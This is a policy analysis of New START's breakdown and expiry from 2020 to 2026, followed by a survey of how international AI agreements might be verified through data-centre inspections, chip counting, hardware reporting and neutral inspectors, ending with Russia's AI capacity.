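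| Inspections | Agreed to a halt in March 2020; closed its sites in August 2022 | Agreed to the halt in March 2020; closed its sites on 1 June 2023 |
| Commission meetings | Called off the November 2022 session; refused an emergency session in March 2023 | Proposed the emergency session |
| Data exchange | Gave its last figures for 1 September 2022; sent no update in March 2023 | Withheld its update on 30 March 2023; published totals on 15 May |
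| Notifications | Stopped on 28 February 2023 | Stopped on 1 June 2023 |
| Telemetry | Refused to meet to agree which launches to share | Said on 1 June 2023 that it would not share any on its own |
| Central limits | Promised to keep them until the treaty expired | Said it was keeping them |
| Launch notices under the 1988 agreement | Promised to continue | Continued |

The launch notices survived because they came from a separate agreement. Since 1988 each country has had to give the other at least a day's notice before launching a long-range missile, including where it will take off and come down. The sender benefits as much as the receiver, because an unannounced test launch could look like an attack. The notices reveal very little, and neither side needs an inspector to know whether it received one. The United States also kept sending notices of major nuclear exercises under a 1989 agreement.

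Russia's promise to keep New START's central limits left out other parts of the treaty, including the ban on interfering with the other side's satellites or hiding weapons from them. That ban would have been the most useful rule to preserve once inspections had ended.

The countermeasures were a quick reply in kind, but they did not persuade Russia to end its suspension. American and Russian officials spoke in late May, and an American official said afterwards that Moscow had "refused to change their current course", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*. NATO countries had been more patient when Russia suspended the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, offering it data and inspections for almost four years, but that had failed too. In both cases Russia seems to have decided that it could do without the information it was losing.

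Closing American sites was largely symbolic because, according to the State Department, Russia had not announced an inspection in the United States since 25 February 2020. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, defended the countermeasures as a way to keep Russia from benefiting from a treaty it refused to follow. This reason is sound even if the countermeasures had no chance of changing Russia's mind.

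### What remote monitoring could still show

The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), which covers 2024, gives the clearest public account of what the United States lost through Russia's suspension. The department assessed "with high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. But it thought Russia had probably been close to the 1,550-warhead cap for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number at times. It could not determine whether Russia had stayed under the cap throughout the year, and it called this "a serious compliance concern".

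The two judgments are consistent because warhead totals rise and fall with maintenance. If a Russian submarine carries 16 missiles with four warheads each, unloading them for a long overhaul takes 64 warheads off the total, and they are added back when the submarine returns to service. A country that starts at 1,549 could exceed the cap for a few weeks because of a shipyard delay, without planning to cheat.

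Before the suspension, Russia would have notified the United States when missiles moved in or out of deployed status. Twice a year, it would also have declared its total number of warheads and the number at each missile and submarine base. A satellite photograph of the submarine in dock cannot show whether the missiles carried three warheads each or five, so an analyst relying on it could say only that between 48 and 80 warheads had left the total.

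A large breach would be much harder to hide than a small one. To add several hundred warheads, Russia would have to move them out of guarded storage and bring specialised vehicles to silo after silo, or bring submarines into port one after another. If satellites or intercepted messages had a 5 percent chance of revealing each operation, ten operations would escape notice 60 percent of the time, but a hundred would do so less than 1 percent of the time. The 5 percent figure is invented, and analysts would still have to distinguish an increase from routine maintenance, but the calculation shows how intelligence agencies can be confident about whether a large increase has happened and unsure about a small one.

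The Federation of American Scientists draws an encouraging conclusion from the same assessment. Even with no inspectors in Russia and no Russian data, the United States had good enough national technical means to suspect that Russia had briefly gone slightly over the limit.

That may give the satellites and intercepts too much credit, because the State Department's doubts partly reflected how close Russia had been to the cap in its last data update. American analysts were still starting from Russia's own figure of 1,549 warheads on 540 missiles and bombers. That averages just under three each, so misjudging the average by a tenth of a warhead would put the total off by 54. Such errors become more likely as Russia replaces missiles and the last declaration gets older.

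The State Department acknowledged that data, notifications and inspectors' visits together would still have left some uncertainty about the exact number. The United States lost a specific Russian statement about each base and the right to check it, which gave Russia a reason to tell the truth.

The department found that the possible excess created no strategic imbalance, and it judged that Russia's violations did not threaten American national security. A few dozen extra warheads would make little difference when each country had about 1,500 deployed.

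The uncertainty did more damage politically. In *Next Steps in Arms Control?*, Michaela Dodge (2025), a critic of the Biden administration's arms control policy, argues that "implausibly confident proclamations" about Russia delay stronger American action. She also argues that helping to defeat Russia in Ukraine should come before preserving a failed agreement. President Trump later said that New START was "being grossly violated". This fairly described the refused inspections and missing data, but the published assessment does not support it as a description of Russia's warhead numbers. Inspectors could have narrowed that argument by reporting what they had counted.

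Russia lost information too, although it may have valued it less because its analysts can already learn a good deal about American nuclear forces from congressional hearings and budget documents. According to CISAC's *Conversation on high ceilings*, Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, told the newspaper *Kommersant* that she was puzzled by suggestions that only Washington would gain from reviving the treaty.

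### The offer of September 2025

On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing the central limits for one year after the treaty expired, if the United States "acts in a similar spirit". He did not offer to restore inspections or data exchanges. The two sides could not extend New START again, because its terms allowed no extension beyond 5 February 2026, as the Congressional Research Service's *Extension of New START Central Limits* (2026) explains.

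The offer suited Russia. If the United States accepted, it would struggle to add warheads in secret, because Congress would have to fund much of the work and newspapers would probably report it. But it would have to rely on intelligence estimates alone to judge whether Russia was complying. Many American officials and analysts also wanted more deployed warheads to deal with China's growing arsenal, and did not want Russia to have a say in the number.

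Even so, the United States had something to gain from accepting the offer. According to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, Gottemoeller warned a Senate committee on 3 February 2026 that Russia could quickly pull ahead if the United States ignored the offer and began adding warheads. An American increase would take months to carry out anyway, so a year's restraint would have delayed it by less than a year.

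The United States could have answered by asking Russia to resume data exchanges and notifications. Inspectors need legal immunity in the host country, which in practice requires a treaty, but two governments can exchange data without one. Russia might well have refused, but that would have shown something about how serious its offer was. Trump said the proposal sounded "like a good idea", then in January told the *New York Times*, "If it expires, it expires." His government never formally replied to the proposal.

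### Expiry and the moratorium

New START expired on 5 February 2026. That day the news site Axios reported that American and Russian negotiators, in Abu Dhabi for talks on Ukraine, had discussed keeping to the treaty's limits informally for at least six months while they negotiated. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Axios did not say whether the arrangement would include any verification, and neither president had approved it.

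Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed part of this account. He said both sides had agreed in Abu Dhabi to behave responsibly and to start talks as soon as possible, but he found it "hard to imagine any informal extension in this sphere", according to The Independent's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*. American officials did not confirm the account. *State Department Official*, a news report on Antiwar.com, says that Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, later said he knew of no gentlemen's agreement to keep the limits. Neither government was acknowledging an obligation to keep them.

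Around the time New START expired, Russia's Foreign Ministry said the treaty no longer bound the country. Days later, on 11 February, the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Putin's moratorium remained in effect, "but only while the United States does not exceed the outlined limits". The Moscow Times (2026) describes this as backtracking. Lavrov added that the United States seemed to be in no hurry to abandon the limits.

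A conditional promise like this depends on each side being able to tell what the other is doing. Höller (2026), in *Russia will uphold nuclear weapons limits of expired treaty, foreign minister says*, calls it a fragile basis for stability, because both governments now have only intelligence assessments. If Russian analysts wrongly concluded that the Americans had exceeded the limit, Lavrov's terms would release Russia from its promise. Reports from each country's inspectors could once have challenged false alarms about the other's missiles.

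### How the limits could fail

The Federation of American Scientists has estimated how many warheads each country could add with the missiles and bombers it already has. The estimates do not show that either country has added any.

The United States has 400 deployed land-based missiles with one warhead each. It could raise the total to as many as 800 warheads by putting three on about half the missiles, or by refilling 50 empty silos as well, though this would take a lot of time and labour. Its submarines could realistically take another 400 to 500 warheads, but loading them would take many months because each boat would have to return to port in turn. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines.

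Loading bombers is the fastest way to increase the number of deployed warheads. The United States stores hundreds of nuclear weapons at its bomber bases and could load them within days or weeks. Because New START counted each nuclear bomber as one warhead, either country could load its bombers fully without exceeding the limits that Lavrov promised to respect.

The federation's estimates also bear on Russia's old complaint about converted submarine tubes. The federation says the United States could reopen the four tubes on each missile submarine that it had disabled to comply with the treaty, and that a July 2025 law provided $62 million for such work after 1 March 2026. The 14 submarines have 56 of these tubes in total, the number Russia said it could not verify. So Russia was right that the conversions were reversible. But the work would probably take months or years and face considerable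 internal opposition, which supports the American claim that the tubes could not launch missiles as they stood.

American plans for a successor treaty would make verification harder. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva on 6 February that a new agreement had to cover all Russian nuclear weapons and address China's buildup. New START did not limit tactical nuclear weapons, which have shorter ranges. DiNanno called Russia's lead in them an "intolerable disadvantage". China's ambassador replied that China would not join disarmament negotiations "at this stage". Trump has said he would make a deal with Russia alone.

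Tactical warheads are harder to check than the ones New START counted. Russia keeps most of its tactical warheads in storage, and many of the aircraft and missiles that could deliver them also carry conventional weapons, so counting launchers would reveal little. Inspectors would probably have to enter storage bunkers, which New START never required. The United States is therefore asking for an agreement that needs more intrusive inspections than those Russia has refused since 2022.

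The Federation of American Scientists finds it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will travel around one another's territory in the near future. A researcher there, working with Igor Morić of Princeton University, has proposed "cooperative technical means", under which the parties would agree to let national or commercial satellites count their missile launchers and track their bombers. This could work for launchers, which negotiators chose to limit in 1972 largely because satellites could count them. But satellites could not count the warheads on a missile, so a treaty that relied on them would have to give up counting those warheads, which was New START's main improvement in verification.

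### From the expiry to the Shenzhen summit

Hopes for early talks faded over the following months. CBS News' *Russia says again that it will stick to limits on nuclear weapons* reports that the two countries agreed to restore high-level military contacts, which had stopped in late 2021. But Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026) reports that on 6 July 2026 Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the United States had chosen an arms race by declining the voluntary limits.

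Later that month Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the United Nations in Geneva, said the treaty had lapsed because Washington had said it was ready to use its capacity to deploy more warheads, according to Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026). DiNanno had mentioned that capacity, but only the day after the treaty expired. Gatilov also left out Russia's suspension, which had made any successor much harder to negotiate. RIA Novosti's *Рябков* (2026) reports that on 20 October Ryabkov said Russia saw no basis for resuming arms control talks with the United States.

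A month later, on 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China. It was the first meeting of the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers. They declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", repeating a sentence Reagan and Gorbachev had endorsed in 1985, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The three governments published nearly identical texts, differing mainly in the order of the leaders' names, according to *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026).

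The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the declaration gave no date for the dialogue and did not mention the arms-reduction negotiations Trump had wanted. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* adds that the declaration set no format for talks and did not commit to a new treaty. The declaration also did not restore inspections or data exchanges. Putin acknowledged afterwards that it set no ambitious goals and said nobody would be forced to comply with it.

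The dialogue could still be useful, because talks on nuclear risk can cover launch notices, emergency communications and exercises, which need no inspectors and which Russia kept up even after suspending New START. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said officials from the three countries would stay in contact. Before the summit, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said it could at best begin a process leading to sustained negotiations, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*. American inspectors had last counted the warheads on a Russian missile more than six years before the leaders met.

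## Inspection in proposals for AI agreements, 2023 to 2026

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) argued that governments could check an AI agreement much as they had checked nuclear ones. The paper appeared two months after Russia suspended New START and three years after Americans last inspected a Russian missile base.

Companies train the most advanced AI models on thousands of specialised chips. Baker considered building a mechanism into those chips that would help show whether their owner was following agreed rules. One rule might require an independent auditor to approve any especially risky training run. Inspectors would visit data centres to confirm that the chips were where the host said they were and that nobody had tampered with them.

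Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, the difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators had overcome. Governments would have to disclose the locations of their data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union had done with their nuclear bases. Rough calculations put the direct cost of inspections at or below what states accept for nuclear safeguards; the IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022. Baker also advised starting with a small, incomplete system, because every strong nuclear verification system had grown out of a weaker one.

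That optimism depends on how one measures success. Baker looked at whether each system had detected serious cheating, and found no known major failures in the strongest ones, including New START's. This measure does not count a host's refusal to admit inspectors as a failure, so New START's record remained clean even after Russia closed its sites.

According to Baker, the IAEA can report a country to the United Nations Security Council because it could not verify the country's compliance, without proving that the country has diverted nuclear material. A refused inspection can be grounds for such a report. Baker notes that in practice the agency seems to wait for fairly clear evidence of a serious violation, and governments then decide what to do. An AI treaty could copy the IAEA's reporting rule, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto a Security Council resolution.

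*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sets out ten ways to detect secret data centres or forbidden training runs. A government could use five without asking permission: satellites, whistleblowers, and data on energy use, customs and payments. Three require the host to admit inspectors to its data centres, chip factories or AI companies. The last two rely on features that manufacturers would build into the chips.

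The paper calls New START's limited number of structured visits "a suggestive precedent" for data-centre inspections. It describes the treaty's 18 yearly inspections in the present tense, though Russia had suspended the treaty eighteen months earlier. It acknowledges that visits may depend on the permission of the country under suspicion, and leaves the question of how other countries should respond to a violation for later research.

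Later proposals add more layers, so that one method can make up for another's weakness. According to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026), researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, think governments would need at least six, including secure hardware, network monitoring, staff interviews, whistleblower protection and ordinary intelligence work. Of these, a government could fully continue only the intelligence work after the host stopped cooperating.

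### Inside a declared data centre

Wasil and colleagues list what inspectors would check at a data centre, and Baker describes how nuclear inspectors check similar things. Together they suggest how an inspection might go.

The host would first declare the site's location and floor plan, the number and model of its AI chips, and a unique identifier for each chip. It would also have to report when chips arrive, leave or fail, or the list would soon be out of date.

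The inspectors would then name the site they wanted to visit, at short notice. The IAEA gives at least 24 hours' notice. A data centre would also need a freeze on movement like New START's, but this would be harder to enforce because a server full of chips fits in the back of a van, while a missile needs a large vehicle. Under START I, inspectors could stand at a site's exits and search what was leaving, and an AI treaty could allow the same.

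The team would compare the inside of the building with its floor plan and count the server racks. IAEA inspectors measure rooms to check floor plans and sometimes use equipment that can detect hidden underground rooms nearby.

Next, the inspectors would check serial numbers. A large site may hold 100,000 chips, too many to examine one by one, so they would take a random sample. They should draw it from the host's list and ask to see those chips, because a missing chip could never be picked by walking through the halls. Picking chips at random in the halls is still worthwhile, because it can reveal chips that the host never declared.

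If 1 percent of the chips on the list are missing, a randomly chosen chip has a 0.99 chance of being present, and the chance that 300 randomly chosen chips are all present is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The inspectors would therefore find at least one missing chip about 95 percent of the time. That is at the top of the 90 to 95 percent range the IAEA aims for with its most sensitive material.

| Share of declared chips missing | 100 checked | 300 checked | 1,000 checked |
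|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 63% | 95% | over 99% |
| 0.1 percent | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 0.01 percent | 1% | 3% | 10% |

Three hundred checks work about as well for a site with 100,000 chips as for one with 10,000. At two minutes per check, one pair of inspectors would need ten hours. This is a great advantage over New START, whose inspectors counted the warheads on a single missile per visit.

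The calculation is valid only if inspectors can trust the identifiers. A number printed on a label is easy to copy, so each chip would need a built-in identifier that is hard to counterfeit. The inspectors would also need a rule for chips that are missing for innocent reasons, such as repair.

Whether a 1 percent gap matters depends on what the missing chips could do. At a site with 100,000 chips, 1,000 would be missing. If each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40 percent of that speed, together they could perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in three months. Wasil and colleagues put the largest training runs of 2024 at roughly 10²⁵ operations, so the missing chips could do almost a third of one. One hundred missing chips could do only about 3 percent of one, so it may not matter much that 300 checks would usually overlook them.

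The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. An AI treaty would need a similar threshold for how many chips are dangerous, and negotiators would have to keep lowering it as developers learned to train equally capable models with less computation.

After checking a cabinet, the inspectors could close it with a tamper-evident seal and leave a camera pointed at it. The next team could check the seal and the recording instead of repeating the count. The IAEA does this with stored nuclear material, which can sit untouched for years. A working data centre is less suited to seals, because chips fail and technicians have to replace them.

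Inspectors can check the chip count separately by measuring the building's electricity use. If 10,000 declared chips each draw a kilowatt, and cooling and other equipment add half as much again, the building should use about 15 megawatts. The host would have to explain a reading of 20 megawatts. Wasil and colleagues warn that such measurements are coarse and may reveal only large violations. Examining the network equipment can also help inspectors judge whether the facility could support a very large training run, which needs many chips that can exchange data quickly.

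Finally, the inspectors would look at how the host had used the chips. They might read activity logs stored on the chips themselves and compare them with the company's records of its training runs. Wasil and colleagues think a visit probably could not detect a forbidden training run unless the chips kept such logs.

### Counting chips and checking what they computed

Counting chips shows a rival how much computing power a country has and where it is. This information is sensitive, but much less so than what the country does with that power. Daley writes that a monitor checking whether a training run stayed below an agreed limit might ask how the chips are connected, how busy they are and what they are working on. The answers could show how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which buildings do national security work and how a leading company trains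 its models.

AI chips are usually legal, and the same cluster may train a forbidden model one month and serve bank customers the next. Daley compares this with biotechnology, where a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Missile inspectors rarely faced this problem, because an undeclared missile was a violation whatever its owner intended.

Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) gives an example of a physical signal that nuclear inspectors could rely on. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles had an identical first stage, but the INF Treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. The article points out that a model's code and weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, give off no comparable signal, so nobody can tell from outside measurements whether a military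 model would obey an order to stand down.

This objection is serious for any treaty about how models behave, but it has less force against a treaty about chips, which inspectors can count. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American think tank, objects to limits on AI in general. NIPP (2026) calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a kind of weapon that a treaty can count and cap. In its view, AI is a general-purpose technology, and countries compete over its industrial inputs, such as chips, factories, energy and skilled people.

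The institute is right that arms control has little experience with technologies that the whole economy uses, but inspectors have counted dual-use inputs before. The IAEA accounts for uranium in civilian power stations without treating nuclear energy as a weapon. A more troubling difference is that a country can run all its reactors without making a bomb, whereas chips that a company bought for ordinary business could also train a dangerous model.

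Negotiators could still settle for a limit they could check, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with missile launchers in 1972. An AI treaty might cap the number of chips in a country or the size of any one cluster, without restricting what the chips compute. Hosts would have less to fear because inspectors would learn less. But the cap would also restrict harmless uses, and checking it would reveal little about what the permitted chips were doing.

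### Reports from the chips themselves

Several proposals aim to reduce the number of visits by using data from the hardware. Wasil and colleagues describe chips that would reveal their location, or send an alert if their owner connected too many of them or ran a forbidden kind of calculation. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is developing software that would run in a protected part of a chip. Free Times reports that the software could confirm whether the chip was running a particular model or being used for training, and send out only a yes or no. Another company, Amodo Design, repeats parts of a data centre's work and compares the results to see whether the centre ran an approved model.

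Baker expects that inspections would still be necessary to confirm that the chips contain the reporting mechanism and that nobody has altered it. Inspectors could do part of this at the chip factory by examining samples during production, but they would also have to enter the building where the chips are used, because the owner could alter them there. Millions of chips already in use lack such a mechanism, and a treaty would have to provide for adding it or retiring them.

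A host that wanted to stop reporting could disconnect the chips. The other side would notice sooner than if it had to wait for the next visit, but it would be left with a list of the chips' last known locations. The United States was in much the same position after Russia stopped sending notifications about its missiles. A list of chips would go out of date faster, because companies replace chips every few years and a missile can stay in its silo for decades.

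Some evidence would still be available if a country refused inspections, because collecting it does not require that country's cooperation. Only one company makes the machines that pattern the most advanced chips, and a handful of factories produce nearly all of those chips. If those factories had admitted inspectors, other governments could still estimate how many chips had gone to a country that later barred inspectors from its data centres. This method would work poorly for a country that made its own chips.

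### Sealed equipment inside the building

The researcher Naci Cankaya has drafted a more ambitious plan, in which a rival would keep its own computers inside the host's data centre. *If you can't trust then verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains a simplified version and calls it the "Glass Perimeter".

All data would enter and leave the building as light in a fibre-optic cable. A splitter, a piece of glass with no electronics, would send a copy of everything going out to the rival's computer. That computer would turn each output into a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the output but does not reveal its contents. The host would check each hash and pass it on to the rival's capital.

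The rival could then choose some of these outputs at random and ask for an audit. The host would have to bring the original request and the model into a sealed room, where a second computer, belonging to the rival, would repeat the calculation and check whether the result matched. That computer could examine everything in the room, but only a signed verdict could leave the room.

The mathematics is the same as for counting chips. If *n* random audits find no violation, the rival can be 95 percent sure that violations make up less than about 3/*n* of the outputs. Three hundred clean audits bring the figure below 1 percent. A rare violation could still be serious, however, and the figure covers only monitored traffic, so it excludes any data centre that the host has not declared.

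Cankaya designed the system mainly for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. Training is harder to check this way. Thousands of chips exchange data constantly and may work for long periods without producing an output, so repeating one step could tie up the whole data centre. The LessWrong post suggests that audits may be easier with newer methods that divide training among groups of chips that communicate less often. It presents this as speculation, and describes the whole plan as a proposal that needs much more work.

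The plan is attractive partly because neither side has to trust the other's chips. According to the post, the United States and Russia talked for decades without agreeing on a chip design that both could trust. The plan comes close to Vaynman's "demonstrable control" because the host sees every message before it goes out.

The proposal would still need inspectors from the rival country to install the splitters, maintain the computers and make sure that no other cable left the building. A basic principle in the post is that adversaries "CAN agree to physical inspection". The two nuclear powers did so for decades, but such an agreement needs the host's consent every day it operates. The host also relays the hashes, so it could stop sending them without touching the equipment. The rival would know at once that something had changed, but it could no longer ask to see the files whose hashes it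 already held.

Managed access is a simpler way to protect secrets, and inspectors could use it now. Hosts could cover screens, hide customers' names and supply the measuring devices, as Russia supplied cameras under New START. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving inspectors enough access to rule out a forbidden training run but too little to see exactly what the chips are working on. This may make hosts more willing to admit inspectors. Every check would still happen inside the building, so if a host refused entry, other countries would have only the results of earlier visits.

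### Whose inspectors

An AI agreement could also use inspectors who work for neither rival. Arms control agreements between two countries offer little precedent for this. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, uses an Uppsala University database to examine 99 ways of verifying compliance across 31 agreements. Of the 61 in bilateral agreements, 58 relied on the parties' own inspectors. In multilateral agreements, the parties did just over half of the checking themselves and left the rest to a body created by the treaty or to an existing outside organisation.

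The figure of 58 out of 61 probably overstates how often governments have made this choice, because it counts each procedure separately and a heavily verified treaty such as START I contains many. Even so, rivals have generally wanted to verify compliance themselves.

Outside organisations carried out 9 of the 13 challenge inspections in the data, although they handled only 21 percent of all the procedures. They tended to have access to wider areas, while the parties' own inspectors examined particular items in more depth. Chennery and colleagues recommend that governments begin by overseeing their own AI companies and meanwhile prepare for an international inspectorate.

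A second Uppsala project suggests that route would be slower. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored the same 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification. START I scored highest, at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84 and the INF Treaty at 53.74. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has many members and covers a very dangerous kind of weapon, scored 18.82. Wan and colleagues found that political conditions explained such differences better than danger did. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted strict checks and could demand them.

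The scores depend on weights the researchers chose, and they measure what a treaty provided for, so New START would have scored the same in 2023, when no inspections took place, as in 2019. For AI, Wan and colleagues expect governments to accept reporting duties and checks triggered by particular events. They think deep access to systems and training data would be much harder to justify.

Neutral inspectors could ease a host's fear that the visitors are working for its main enemy. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, published in Sydney in September 2026, proposes that Australia could provide verification for AI agreements. Both Washington and Beijing would have to regard the provider as neutral, which would be difficult for a close American ally to achieve. Neutral inspectors would also need the host's permission to enter. If the host refused, they would be no more able to inspect the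 facility than a rival government, though their report of the refusal would be more credible.

Outside inspectors also depend on governments. Baker concludes that the IAEA has relied on tips from national intelligence agencies to find undeclared nuclear sites. Before the 1990s its inspectors concentrated on declared sites, and Iraq came close to building a bomb in secret facilities. A data-centre inspectorate that visited only declared sites could miss secret ones in the same way.

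### Daley's three warnings

Daley examines what could go wrong with an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare any training run above a set amount of computation and let each other monitor it. Both could keep developing AI, and each would gain some warning of what the other was doing. Daley assumes that both want this, but a country that expected a short lead in AI to become permanent would have little reason to agree.

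Daley first warns that the evidence a monitor needs is mixed with secrets, as Coe and Vaynman argued about weapons. He wants designers to aim for "filterability", meaning that the host can confirm what a monitor collected, kept and passed on. Recent experiments have limited leaks of secrets in six narrow tasks, but Daley says it is still conjecture whether anyone could do this for a whole monitoring system against a hostile state.

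Daley also warns that better monitoring can make spying easier. A series of harmless-looking reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. Analysts could learn much more by combining the reports with satellite pictures, job advertisements and electricity data. They could also store the reports and study them years later with better AI, so a host has to consider what future systems might infer from the data it hands over.

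The third warning, which draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification, is that no instrument can determine how much certainty is enough for a government. During the test ban talks, scientists knew that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents of a ban stressed how well this might work, while supporters stressed how hard it would be. Daley expects the same argument over AI, with opponents of a treaty able to present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify it.

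He thinks these problems make each other worse. A host that fears spying will restrict access, so the other side will be less sure that the host is complying. Politicians on that side will demand stricter checks, which will make the host more afraid of spying. Better AI can speed up this cycle because it helps the monitor both detect cheating and learn secrets.

This account of how negotiations stall is convincing, and the test ban talks of 1963 fit it well, but it explains less about how inspections end once they have begun. In August 2022 the United States had not raised its standard of proof. It was asking only for visits that Russia had accepted twelve years earlier, but Russia had changed its mind about the relationship between the two countries.

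Daley's remedies are mostly meant to slow the cycle. He wants governments to agree in advance on which kinds of cheating to test for, trusted experts to measure how likely a verification system is to catch them, and joint experiments before either side commits to a position. An international group of scientists spent two decades on such work for the nuclear test ban, but Daley says AI can't wait that long. He also wants monitoring during training and a quick procedure for challenges, because a warning is too late if inspectors discover a violation only after the model has been trained and copied.

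### Whether politics or tools come first

Panda and McKeon agree that AI researchers are doing badly needed technical work, but they expect it to face the same problems as nuclear verification. They write that technology limited what nuclear inspectors could do, but that the main obstacles to strong verification have been political, both domestic and international.

The Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties* takes nearly the opposite view. It says nuclear limits came about "largely because of technology", since rivals could not trust each other's promises until they had tools to check them. It calls on governments to urgently build similar tools for AI.

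Real cases support both views. Satellites made the launcher limits of 1972 possible after the Soviet Union had rejected inspections. But the INF and New START inspectors worked largely by looking, counting and measuring, and much of their equipment was of a kind already available in 1963. The difference was that Moscow had since become willing to let inspectors in.

The case for developing verification tools is stronger for AI than for missiles. In 1963, a government willing to open its missile silos could have had them inspected with a tape measure and a torch. Today there is no accepted way for a government to prove what its chips have computed without giving away its models. An agreement that depends on such proof therefore needs new tools, though they would be far from sufficient.

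Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that inspection methods are worth developing now, even if the worst risks never appear. They are not sure that governments should slow AI down at all, but they want the United States to have the option of an agreement with a country it distrusts.

In *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Shapira interviewed Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the founders of Gladstone AI, who had been talking to experienced arms control negotiators. The Harrises do not expect a treaty between the United States and China as things stand, partly because the Senate would have to approve it, but they think a deadly AI accident could push the two presidents into a sudden deal. Jeremie Harris said that the United States lacks the technology to confirm with confidence that China had stopped.

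Panda and McKeon also advise doing the technical work before a political opening appears. They differ from the toolmakers mainly over how much a good tool can help create that opening. In August 2022 Russia and the United States had a complete inspection procedure that both had used for nine years, with agreed equipment and trained teams, but Russia still did not let the inspectors back in.

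## Whether Russia would accept inspection of AI facilities

No Russian official appears to have said publicly whether Russia would let foreign inspectors into a data centre. Russian officials often talk about AI, but mostly about who should write the rules and own the technology. How they would treat an inspector depends partly on how much Russia has to protect.

### What Russia has to inspect

Russia has far less AI computing power than the United States or China. Reliable totals are hard to find, but the indirect evidence is fairly consistent. A *Wall Street Journal* analysis of United Nations trade data, carried in To Vima's *Putin Wanted AI Supremacy*, found that Russia's imports of AI chips had fallen 84 percent from before the war. The actual fall was probably smaller, because chips sent through middlemen in Central Asia may be recorded as exports to other countries. But an expert told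 the newspaper that the crucial problem with such routes was buying chips "at scale".

A 2024 index cited in the Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* ranked Russia 31st of 83 countries in AI, with the United States first and China second. Kirill Chernovol of the Gaidar Institute, a Moscow research organisation, is more generous, saying in the institute's *Kirill Chernovol* (2026) that Russia can claim to be a "secondary AI power" because its cloud companies run about as many AI clusters as those of Singapore or Japan. That comparison doesn't account for the number of chips in each cluster. bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race* reports that Russian use of AI chips through the cloud rose 507 percent in a year, but the scale of that use is unclear without the starting level.

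The Russian state owns an important part of the country's AI industry. Sber, a state-owned bank, makes the GigaChat model and runs the country's main AI conference. *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (Kiselev, 2026) describes GigaChat and similar products as niche goods for the domestic market, particularly the state sector. The most successful Russian technology companies have moved abroad. Nebius, which the founder of the Russian internet company Yandex set up in the Netherlands, has a multi-billion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with AI computing power. Inspectors could visit its Dutch facilities without Russia's permission.

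Little public information exists about how many Russian data centres serve both the army and civilian customers. A country short of advanced chips has a reason to share them between military and civilian users, and the Jamestown Foundation describes Russian military AI as built on imported Western chips. But armies usually prefer to keep their computers separate. An inspector would have to assume that a large state-owned cluster might have military users, and Russia would have to worry about what the inspector might learn about them.

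### Whether an agreement would need Russian sites

An agreement limiting the largest AI training runs could probably begin without inspecting any Russian chips, because the companies most able to carry out such runs are American and Chinese. Russia would matter more if it hosted chips belonging to one of those countries. *Russia turning Siberia into an AI computing hub* (Aris, 2026) reports that a crackdown on cryptocurrency mining has freed gigawatts of electrical capacity in eastern Russia. Cheap hydropower and cold air make the region attractive for data centres, and Chinese technology companies have begun to show interest.

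Even a small part of that capacity could power a large training run. Suppose each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, runs at 40 percent of that speed and needs 1.5 kilowatts including cooling. A 100-megawatt site could then power about 67,000 chips, which could perform about 2 × 10²⁶ operations in three months. That is about five times what Meta used to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, one of the biggest training runs of 2024. A Chinese company would still have to send tens of thousands of chips to Siberia, but a treaty that let inspectors visit every data centre in China and none in Russia would give China a good reason to send them.

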